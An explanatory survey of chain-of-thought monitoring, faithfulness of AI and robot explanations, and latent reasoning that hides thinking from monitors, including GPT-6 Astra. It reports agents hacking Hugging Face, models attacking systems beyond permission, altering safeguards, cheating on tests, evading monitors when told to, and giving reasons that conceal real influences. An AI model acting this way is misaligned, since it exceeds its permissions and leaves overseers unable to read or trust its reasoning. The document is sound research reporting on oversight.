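$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{d}{R}\right)\times\sqrt{s_0\, s_1}.$$

Suppose a model gives the cued answer in 60 of 100 responses with the cue and 20 of 100 without it. Then $R = (0.6 - 0.2)/0.6 \approx 0.67$, so the cue caused at least 40 of the 60. The monitor reads the reasoning and flags 30 of the 60, so $d = 0.5$ and $d/R = 0.75$. It also wrongly flags 8 of the other 40 responses with the cue and 2 of the 100 without it, which gives $s_1 = 0.80$ and $s_0 = 0.98$. The score is $0.75 \times \sqrt{0.98 \times 0.80} \approx 0.66$.

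The detection rate of 0.75 is an upper limit because it assumes that all 30 flags fell on answers that the cue had caused. If the cue caused exactly 40 answers, the monitor might instead have flagged only 10 of them and all 20 of the others, a detection rate of 0.25. Fu and colleagues prove that the true rate can lie anywhere between these limits, and Guan and colleagues derived equivalent limits in October 2026. Using 0.25 instead of 0.75 lowers the example's score to 0.22.

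Choosing the upper or lower limit can reverse a conclusion. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model to describe how added information affected its reasoning, its score on one task rose by 12.5 points using the upper limit but fell by 6.2 points using the lower one. On most tasks, the score improved under both limits, so developers may be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but leaves open how well the gains persist after further training.

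Other developers have adopted Guan and co-workers' public tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports scores based on 30 responses with each cue and 30 without. It also covers a monitor's ability to identify the steps a model took to complete a task, such as the intermediate results in a proof.

### Who reads all this text?

One small model in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study wrote an average of about 5,500 tokens of reasoning per mathematics problem. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day at 5,000 tokens each produces roughly 3.75 million words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one day's reasoning.

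People therefore read samples and leave the rest to another language model. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the agent can retry the step. A monitor that accepts bad reasoning is more dangerous. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models grade security analyses by three other models. The jury had the program code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

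In one analysis, a model claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. A jury of models could read the reasoning and unanimously accepted it. Two human experts rejected it because the copying functions stop at the same character as the function that measures the length. With stricter instructions, the jury made the opposite mistake and labelled almost no analyses correct. The jurors were not the strongest models available by late 2026, so stronger models may do better.

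In a second study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. But a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning added nothing measurable. Access to the reasoning has helped in other settings. Fu and colleagues cite work on coding agents in which monitors caught more cheating on tests when they could read the chain of thought as well as the actions.

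A monitor can also miss misbehavior because it isn't running. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been on.

Many users never see the raw reasoning because the developer shows them only a summary. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was and may leave out the hesitation and changes of mind that an auditor needs to judge how sure the model was. A summary can therefore be easier to read than the original but less useful as evidence. Developers may withhold the original because competitors could train their own models on it, or because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model kept out of its answer.

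### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman examined what three leading developers had published by mid-October 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Own measures | Own measures | The 0 to 4 scale |
| Faithfulness | Scores for unfaithful thinking in an automated audit | Own evaluations | Not systematically in its safety reports |
| Harmful behaviour caught | Results on several sets of adversarial tests | Overall rates, with separate scores for adversarial conditions | Tests in software environments and with bait |
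| Benefit over watching actions alone | Sabotage tests with and without the reasoning | In model reports since GPT-5.4 Thinking | Monitors that see actions, reasoning or both |

They rate disclosure as complete only for the last row, where all three companies report results. Even there, the companies use different tasks and measures, so a reader cannot rank them. No company reports faithfulness tests that cover all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

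Recent company reports suggest that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Google DeepMind says monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that bad publicity alone may not make companies keep reasoning readable.

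Most of these figures come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend sharing the raw reasoning and relevant details of how the model is built with qualified outsiders, such as evaluators who work inside the companies. There is some precedent for this in a pilot assessment in early 2026, when developers shared raw chains of thought from their internal models with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms.

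## Do an agent's stated reasons explain what it did?

An evaluator who audits an agent's raw reasoning searches it for problems, including ones nobody has asked about. An explanation answers a particular person's "why?". When a nurse asks the hospital's delivery robot why the medicine is late, she is asking about one event, and often about an alternative too, such as why the robot didn't use the other lift. In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) note that somebody in a hospital room can't wait for a thorough audit. The robot has to answer briefly and leave out most of the causes, but they insist that the causes it gives must be the real ones.

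Auditors can use reasoning that is only partly faithful, but the nurse is more vulnerable to errors because she will probably act on the answer. If the robot wrongly blames the lift, she may send the next urgent delivery by a slower route.

### Reasoning, later account and justification

Suppose the robot writes "The lift is full, so I will wait for the next one" and then waits. The robot wrote this reasoning before acting, so it can influence what the robot does. An hour later the nurse asks about the delay, and a language model reads the log and replies, "The lift was busy." This explanation may be true, but it can't have caused the delay because it was written afterwards.

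The robot might instead reply that robots must give way to patients at the lifts. This is a justification because it cites a rule to show that waiting was acceptable. A justification can be sound even if the rule played no part in the decision, just as a daydreaming driver can happen to keep to the speed limit.

Sometimes a rule is also part of the explanation. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot that is low on power but stays still because a child is standing in front of its charger. Unless the robot mentions the rule against endangering people, it seems to have simply failed to recharge. But Arnold and colleagues consider a phrase like "I'm just trying to help" manipulative if no such rule guides the robot's decisions.

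### Does text written before acting move the robot?

Other models often wrote the training examples for embodied chain of thought after the fact, so a robot's text could be a commentary with no effect on its arm. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* by changing the robot's text.

Trinh and colleagues used DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning, computes the robot's next ten movements from the camera image, the instruction and the reasoning, and then repeats the process. Their main test was LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. All take place in the same scene, so the image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. They used a program to replace every object name in the instruction or in the reasoning with the name of another object, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran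 each combination 600 times.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct reasoning, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

The correct reasoning for the last row came from running the same model on the right instruction and the current image, and keeping only the passage it wrote. The robot then received this passage with the wrong instruction, so the right goal appeared only in the passage. Success rose by 47.8 percentage points compared with the row above, a little over half of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction. All ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. These gains show that the text influenced the robot's actions and was not mere commentary.

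Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. It fell 38.0 points short. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the movements, or the model may have coped badly with two conflicting texts. The researchers' method of inserting the passage also duplicated the markers around it, which may have had some effect. They didn't test the wrong instruction with no reasoning, so the 47.8 points combine the benefits of adding a correct passage and of removing a wrong one.

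Editing the reasoning lowered scores most when language alone determined the goal. In an earlier round of tests, swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered the model's score by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal. The drop was 6.2 points on tasks where the robot had to pick one of two identical bowls, 4.7 on long tasks that the scene largely determined, and 3.2 on tasks where it had to put a particular object in a basket. The same model's dependence on its written reasoning can therefore range from heavy to very slight, depending on the task.

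Models differ too. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another robot model, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction.

The second row of the table shows that DeepThinkVLA completed the right task in about three runs out of four although its reasoning named the wrong objects. Reading that text as the reason for the robot's movements would have been a mistake. The text was one cause of what the robot did, alongside the instruction and the image, but it doesn't show how much it contributed in a given run.

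### Does the text describe the real basis of the action?

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and point out that such reasoning need not be faithful. Suppose engineers train the delivery robot to write "Someone may be behind this door, so I will slow down" at every doorway, and it then has fewer collisions. Later the hospital repaints its yellow door frames white. The robot still writes the sentence but drives through at full speed. Learning to write about doors had helped the network notice doorways, but the robot slowed down because of the yellow paint, not for the reason it stated.

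Foutter and colleagues looked for such a gap in NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo. They compared its versions from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the camera image. The researchers also recorded which version's predicted path was closer to the human driver's.

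The car's sideways position improved most reliably in scenes where the later version's reasoning had improved, as we would expect if better reasoning caused better driving. But the later version also often predicted a better path when its reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. The comparison can't establish why the car took a particular path, but it shows that better driving is poor evidence of better explanations.

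The driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before it predicts a path. A smaller vision-language model named Pinocchio, trained as a critic, checks whether each part of this reasoning fits the others. Two driving models were compared, one rewarded in training for accurate paths and the other also for the critic's approval. For each check, the table gives an invented example of a failure, in which a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the share of about 20,000 German driving scenes that each model passed.

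| Parts compared | Example of a failure | Path reward only | Path reward and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | The description leaves out the tree | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | The text describes a tree, then gives a red light as the reason to stop | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The text argues for changing lanes, then selects "keep lane" | 95.5% | 97.3% |
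| Manoeuvre and path | The text selects "change lane", but the path goes straight on | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | The text argues for slowing down, but the car speeds up | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five checks | | 43.4% | 61.4% |

As a tradeoff, the critic's model produced paths that were about 4% less accurate. The improvement may also look larger than it is, because Google's Gemini both labelled the examples that trained the critic and graded the final results. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the comparison.

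Passing all five checks doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could compute its path directly from the image and separately write reasoning that matches it. Their strict definition of faithfulness requires an intervention like the one Trinh and colleagues carried out. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right and stay off its original path, whatever it sees. DeepThinkVLA would fail this test, since it usually still completed the original task after its reasoning was changed.

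Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasoning to help most in rare situations. They had Gemini add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images of ordinary roads, and counted how often a model recognised the hazard and changed its path for that reason. The model trained with the critic did so in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for a newer Alpamayo model. The difference was larger when they judged the path alone, which was suitable in 31.8% of scenes compared with 15.4%. In a scene with a cyclist, the model trained only on paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. None of the models had been trained on AI-made images, which may partly explain the low scores.

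### Reasons taken from a record of rules

A robot that decides by explicit rules can report which rule determined its decision. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) demonstrates this with DIARC, a robot architecture that translates English commands into logic. Before obeying, the robot checks whether the speaker has authority over it, whether it is able to act, whether it is obliged or permitted to, and whether the action would break a norm.

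In one demonstration, a person tells the robot to hand over a mug that belongs to Ravenna. The robot has a rule that, in simplified form, reads

$$\text{belongsTo}(x,y)\,\wedge\,\neg\,\text{permitted}(y,\text{use}(x))\;\rightarrow\;\neg\,\text{proper}(\text{use}(x)).$$

Both conditions on the left are true, so the robot concludes that using the mug would be improper and refuses. A language generator then turns the same two conditions into the answer that the mug belongs to Ravenna and the robot needs her permission. This answer both explains and justifies the refusal, because it cites the rule that blocked the action. Shapiro's robot had a similar advantage, since it built its reports from the structures it had executed.

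The robot's answers are selective. When a person tells it to walk backwards, it refuses, saying it has no rear sensors. It doesn't mention that it could also have moved if someone it trusted had told it the way was clear. The person then says the area is safe, and the robot replies that it can't know this because it doesn't trust the speaker.

A rule-based explanation can also be faithful to the decision but misleading about the world. In one demonstration, a person teaches the robot the steps of a squat, but it refuses to do one, saying it doesn't know how to crouch down. Its body can't crouch, but nobody had entered that in its knowledge base, so a listener might waste time trying to teach it. In another demonstration, the robot refuses to drop a knife from its raised hand because that would be unsafe. It had just raised the knife without objection, since none of its rules covered that.

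The four dialogues were prepared in advance, so they show that the method works but not how often it would work in a real hospital. The rules also can't explain what happened before the robot applied them. For example, if the camera software had mistaken another mug for Ravenna's, the robot would have given the same answer.

Explicit goals make it easier for an agent to explain why it did one thing rather than another. Arnold and colleagues describe a shopping robot that should leave with as many items as possible but must never steal. It can afford a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. If asked why it didn't bring both, the robot can work out that doing so would have required stealing, which its priorities forbid no matter what it might gain.

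A language agent could give the same answer in better English, and its instructions might contain the same two rules. But a rule can be in the agent's input without determining its choice, and coding agents often ignore the rules in their instruction files. To find out whether the rule about stealing determined the choice, someone would have to remove it and run the agent again.

### People misreport their reasons too

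*Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), describes experiments in which people gave mistaken accounts of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases give whatever reason seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

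The parallel shows that a sincere, fluent explanation can be wrong, so fluency is no evidence that an agent's account is true. It also suggests comparing an agent's account with an outsider's guess. When Mayne and colleagues made this comparison with language models, a model's own explanation was only slightly more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's explanation.

The experiment with shoppers doesn't show that language models produce false explanations by the same mechanism as people, or that explanations from either are usually false. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so their explanations are more like an account composed after acting than like reasoning that a robot reads before it moves. Researchers can also return a machine to exactly the same state and change one sentence or one object, which they can't do with a shopper.

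### What the law asks for

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, available on the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Refusing someone a loan could qualify, but a hospital robot's late delivery probably wouldn't.

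Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amending law, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed many duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that dates the amendments don't address stay the same. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before December 2027.

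Article 86 doesn't explicitly require an explanation to be faithful. The nearest guidance comes from a case under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in which a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer was entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A fluent explanation that misrepresented how the system reached its result would not meet that standard. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the consumer group BEUC, argues that Article 86 should be read the same way. That is plausible, since people can't effectively challenge a decision if the reasons they are given are false, but the judgment concerned only the GDPR.

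Disclosing thousands of words of raw reasoning would probably not be enough either, even if the reasoning were faithful. The court held that merely disclosing an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. An expert with access to the system can check this by running the system again with, say, a higher income, without relying on the system's own explanation.

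## What does an agent gain by reasoning without words?

Designers let some agents reason in numbers because words are slow to produce and describe some things badly, especially positions, forces and the right moment to act. The drawback is that a customer, a nurse or an auditor can't read the agent's reasoning.

### What words leave out

"Put the cup to the left of the plate" could mean two centimetres from the plate or forty, and it doesn't specify whose left. "Press gently" calls for one force on an egg and another on a doorbell. *Physical Words* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rotate", which names an operation without describing the motion.

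A sentence can be precise if it contains numbers, and some robot models write coordinates. But a seven-joint arm that receives 50 commands a second needs 350 numbers a second. At three tokens per number, the model would have to write more than 1,000 tokens for each second of movement. Someone would also have to decide in advance which quantities the text should include.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point to a mismatch in timing between verbal reasoning and robot control. A line such as "first stack the bowls, then put away the plates" can apply for a minute, while the robot needs new commands several times a second. Because the same line covers hundreds of commands, it gives little help in choosing the next one.

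Writing out its thoughts also delays the robot. A model that produces 50 tokens a second takes two seconds to write a 100-token thought. A cup that slides off an 80-centimetre-high table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, before the model has finished writing.

### How much fits into a token?

A model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, one token can carry at most

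$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}.$$

A vector (a list of numbers inside the network) with 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each could hold 128,000 bits, about 7,700 times as much as a single token.

Both figures are upper bounds. A token carries 16.6 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, but after "I went to the" a few words have most of the probability. The vector would carry 128,000 bits only if the network used each possible pattern of bits to represent something different, but many of the vector's numbers rise and fall together, and later layers respond almost identically to two vectors that differ only in the last few bits of each number. Nobody knows how many bits a vector contributes to a particular step of reasoning.

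The comparison also overstates what a model loses by writing, because only results sent from the top of the network back to the bottom have to pass through a token. Latent reasoning methods let the model send back more information.

### Two ways to skip the writing

When a standard model writes, the software looks up the vector that represents the chosen token and feeds it in at the bottom of the network. Coconut, a method that Hao and co-workers published in 2024, skips the choice of a token. While the model is in its latent mode, the top vector goes straight back in at the bottom. If $h_t$ is the top vector at step $t$, $w_t$ the chosen token, $E(w_t)$ the vector for that token and $x_{t+1}$ the next input, then

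$$\text{writing: } x_{t+1} = E(w_t), \qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1} = h_t.$$

A model has to learn to reason without words. Hao and co-workers started from examples of written reasoning and replaced the first written step with latent steps. After some training they replaced the second written step as well, and continued until the model wrote only its answer.

Recurrent depth adds computation before each token instead. Geiping and co-workers (2025) built a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, which Raschka describes. Two layers process the input, four more layers then run repeatedly, and two final layers produce the token. Each pass through the four middle layers, $R$, starts from the result of the previous pass, $s_k$, and the output of the first two layers, $e$:

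$$s_{k+1} = R(s_k, e).$$

With 32 passes, the model applies $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers, although it stores only eight. Geiping and co-workers varied the number of passes during training so that users could choose it later. Scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight passes, while mathematics and programming benefited from more passes.

Suppose a model has to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. It might compute that he runs nine sprints, then multiply by 60. The methods differ in whether anyone can see the nine:

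| Method | Text the model might write | Where it keeps the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | "3 × 3 = 9 sprints. 9 × 60 = 540. He runs 540 metres." | In the text |
| Recurrent depth | "3 × 3 × 60 = 540. He runs 540 metres." | In the numbers it passes around the loop before writing "540" |
| Coconut | "He runs 540 metres." | In a vector it feeds back to itself |

A recurrent-depth model still writes a token after each set of passes, so a long calculation leaves some trace in the text, whereas Coconut can take many steps in a row without writing a token.

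Hao and co-workers gave Coconut this sprint problem and converted its first latent thought into the most likely tokens, which included both "9" and "180". These are the first results of two different routes to the answer, $3 \times 3 = 9$ and $3 \times 60 = 180$, whereas a written step would have had to follow only one route.

Keeping several options open seems to help with searching. On logic puzzles that required finding a path through many linked statements, Coconut was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school mathematics, however, written reasoning was more accurate, at 42.9% compared with 34.1%. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so they don't show which method would do better in a current model.

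Developers are also interested in recurrent depth because it saves money, though estimates of the saving vary widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a 2026 study that held computation per token, parameter count and memory use roughly equal, and estimated that looping reduced training computation by only 6.8% to 18%.

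### What robots gained in 2026

Four robot studies from 2026 replace some or all of the written reasoning with numbers. In *VisualThink-VLA*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare text and numbers most directly. They gave a robot model extra information about the scene, such as where objects and their edges are and what has just moved. One version received this information as text and another as vectors, with a small network selecting the kinds of information that mattered at that moment. The table shows results for both versions on BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings, and for a separate model that writes an embodied chain of thought.

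| Help before acting | Success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 0.35 s |
| Written embodied chain of thought | 85.1% | 8.38 s |
| Scene information as text | 87.5% | 1.38 s |
| Scene information as vectors | 89.5% | 0.37 s |

Most of the improvement in success came from the extra information, since the text version improved nearly as much. Vectors mainly saved time. Averaged over all the datasets, they cut the time per step from 1.43 to 0.40 seconds and raised success from 87.2% to 90.1%.

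Some models that reason in text take much less than 8.38 seconds. A version of DeepThinkVLA, the model whose reasoning Trinh and colleagues edited, usually needed 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. It also outscored the model that reasons in vectors, 98.6% to 97.7%, on one set of simulated tasks with different objects. A simulator usually waits while the model computes, so these scores don't account for the harm a slow robot would do if something fell or a person walked past. Gao and colleagues tested their system on a real arm, but didn't compare it there with a model that reasons in text.

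*Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (Li, Li et al., 2026) avoided the delay by using words only during training. Google's Gemini wrote an explanation for each phase of a human demonstration, such as gripping or turning a bottle. Training then pushed the robot model's internal vectors for that phase towards a vector representing the explanation. The trained robot neither reads nor writes these explanations, so it runs as fast as before.

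In simulation, this robot adjusted a bottle successfully in 90% of trials, compared with 70% for the original model. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same human demonstrations without the explanations, which succeeded in 79%. When the researchers instead supplied the explanations as text input, success was 71%. The method also helped with two tasks that weren't in the demonstrations, raising success from 45% to 54% and from 20% to 26%. But the robot can't use this reasoning to replan when something unexpected happens, and it leaves no reasoning for people to read.

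Wu and colleagues kept a reasoning step at run time but made it entirely numerical. Before each group of 16 movements, their model computes up to two latent thoughts. During training, a second copy of the model had to predict the right movements from the same thoughts, which discouraged the first copy from developing a code that only it could use. On a two-armed robot, average success on subtasks rose from about 49% with π0.5, the model they started from, to about 69%. On a mobile robot, it rose from about 59% to about 75%. The paper reports these gains as 40.4% and 26.3%, which are relative increases.

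In simulations by Wu and colleagues, latent thoughts explain only part of the improvement over π0.5. On a test that changes objects, positions, wording and goals, the full model scored 64.0% and π0.5 scored 58.0%. Without latent thoughts, but with the other design changes, the model still scored 60.6%. With thoughts but without the training that kept them in an orderly, shared format, it scored 59.2%, which was worse than having no thoughts. A larger channel is therefore not enough unless the network also learns to organise its contents. Wu and colleagues didn't compare their method with written reasoning or report how much delay it added.

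Liu and colleagues combined words and vectors. Their model predicts which of 16 action words, such as "pick" or "rotate", will apply at several moments in the near future. The vector behind each word also has to match what the camera or touch sensors will register at that moment. On four real tasks, including picking up paper and driving screws, the robot succeeded 71.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for FTP-1, which also had touch sensors, and 45.8% for π0.5, which did not. The new model made 4.9 decisions a second, or 10.6 after the researchers optimised the software.

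In simulation, words alone scored 97.4% on long tasks, vectors alone 97.0% and the combination 99.6%. On lifting a can, words alone scored 67%, while vectors that predicted the camera image scored 83%. This fits the idea that words are good enough for keeping track of the order of steps but poor at describing contact with an object. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues listed chaining skills into long behaviours as a challenge for purely numerical control, but on these long tasks vectors alone did about as well as words.

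### GPT-6 Astra

None of these robots could do much harm by hiding its reasoning, but the same trade-off is more serious for a general agent that can write code and use the internet. That is why *The Information* caused alarm when it reported on 1 September 2026, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. His group had just investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and he said the investigation would have been badly hampered without the agents' chains of thought.

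OpenAI has not published Astra's design or denied that it uses recurrent depth. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses some looping.

Pachocki cited Astra's depth, the number of sequential computations needed to produce a token, as evidence that it can still be monitored. He put that depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Running the same layers twice doubles the depth, as does having twice as many layers, so his statement fits either design, but it rules out a model that loops dozens of times before each token, as the one by Geiping and co-workers can. Outsiders can't work out Astra's exact depth from his statement, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth either.

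When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, more often nearly empty, and often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. In two others, on destructive actions and on medical questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In the medical test, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, mainly on tasks it could do without written reasoning.

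OpenAI has two main pieces of evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It recreated 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work and had each model continue them with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, such as changing a safeguard to push through unreviewed code, and 73 by Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face hack, each model was given a very hard or impossible task and could cheat by attacking a system it had no permission to access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

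The first result is weaker than it looks because it depends on a monitor. If the monitor reads the chain of thought, as OpenAI's production monitor does, it may flag fewer actions because Astra's reasoning contains less information. This can't explain the whole difference, since many serious actions are visible without the reasoning. The second result depends less on what the model writes, but Astra's reasoning in the coding tasks referred to a possible test more often than Sol's did (9.6% against 2.8%), and a model may behave better when it treats a task as a possible test.

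The UK's AI Security Institute found less reassuring behaviour in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra always discussed the limits of the exercise in its chain of thought, so someone reading it could still notice a risk in some of these cases.

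### Did the architecture cause the fall?

OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability to its models' growing ability. Pachocki said the trend was negative "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, the alignment researcher Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, gave the same explanation. Korbak also said he was deeply worried about losing chain-of-thought monitoring, which had no good substitute.

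Raschka also doubts that looping is the cause. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct, so it writes less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar results, but few people would conclude from this that Sol's reasoning is much harder to interpret.

A simple mechanism supports the critics, since a model that can compute more before each token has less need to write things down. OpenAI's system card also rejects an architectural cause only for Astra's greater ability to control how its chain of thought looks, not for the related fall in monitorability.

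The two explanations overlap, because looping may be one of the things that made Astra more capable. To separate them, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in looping and compare how well a monitor can read their reasoning. Raschka describes a small experiment that comes close. A model that received its own top vector along with each new token wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after the model had learned to follow instructions. The study had no comparison model with additional ordinary layers, so it can't separate the two explanations.

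Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

### How much can Astra do without writing?

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a study by outside researchers, tries to measure what Astra can do without written reasoning. The researchers told Astra to answer immediately and compared its success with the time people need for the same tasks. They estimate that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. The AI Security Institute's estimate for Astra, based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes.

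The estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so there were too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets that would take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. On the tasks with short answers, this lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. Leaving out the sets that were too easy to be informative gave 9 minutes instead. These figures are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the estimate with the imaginary sets was only about a minute and a half, so Astra can reliably do much less work without writing.

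One side experiment shows that tokens can help a model even when they have no useful content. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem raised Astra's score from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contained no information about the problem, so they probably helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Reading them would not have shown anyone how the model solved the problem.

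If the estimate is roughly right, an agent could sometimes do the equivalent of half an hour of human thinking between two lines of text. Pachocki's limit on depth doesn't rule this out, because training can teach a network to do more within the same number of layers.

### Can an agent have both?

In 2021, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed quasilinguistic neural representations, a medium between language and bare vectors. He thought words were a poor medium for neural networks partly because training works through small adjustments, and nobody can adjust a word slightly. His representations keep the structure of a sentence as a graph, a set of points joined by links, but replace the words with vectors.

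The household robot's belief about the red cup would then have one point for the cup, one for the table and one for the door. Like the logical formula, the links would show that the cup is on the table and that the table, not the cup, is near the door. The cup's vector could also record its exact shade and tilt, which neither the formula nor the English sentence includes. A person could follow the structure directly but would need the vectors translated, which would lose some detail. Drexler's paper proposes this approach but does not report a working system.

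People can read a small part of the internal representation of Liu and colleagues' robot, because every vector comes with an action word. In 2,000 sampled frames, the predicted words matched labels from another AI model 90.5% of the time. So an observer could usually tell that the robot was about to pick something up, but not how hard it would grip or why it had chosen that object.

Other researchers leave the latent representation as it is and try to translate it. The simplest method, which revealed "9" and "180" in Coconut, treats an internal vector as if the model were about to write a word from it and lists the most likely tokens. This works only when a single word can express much of what the vector represents. Karvonen and co-workers (2025) trained language models to take another model's vectors as input and answer questions about them in English. These "activation oracles" could recover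 facts that a model had learned in training but that appeared nowhere in its input. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) trains a robot's latent thoughts from the start so that a separate language model can put them into words.

A translator of this kind is itself a language model, so it can produce a fluent sentence that the vector doesn't support. Auditors would then have to check whether the translator's text is faithful, as they would with the agent's own text. They could test it much as Trinh and colleagues tested a robot's written reasoning. If the translation reads "I am slowing down because someone may be behind the door", they can remove the part of the vector that supposedly represents the person and see whether the robot still slows down.
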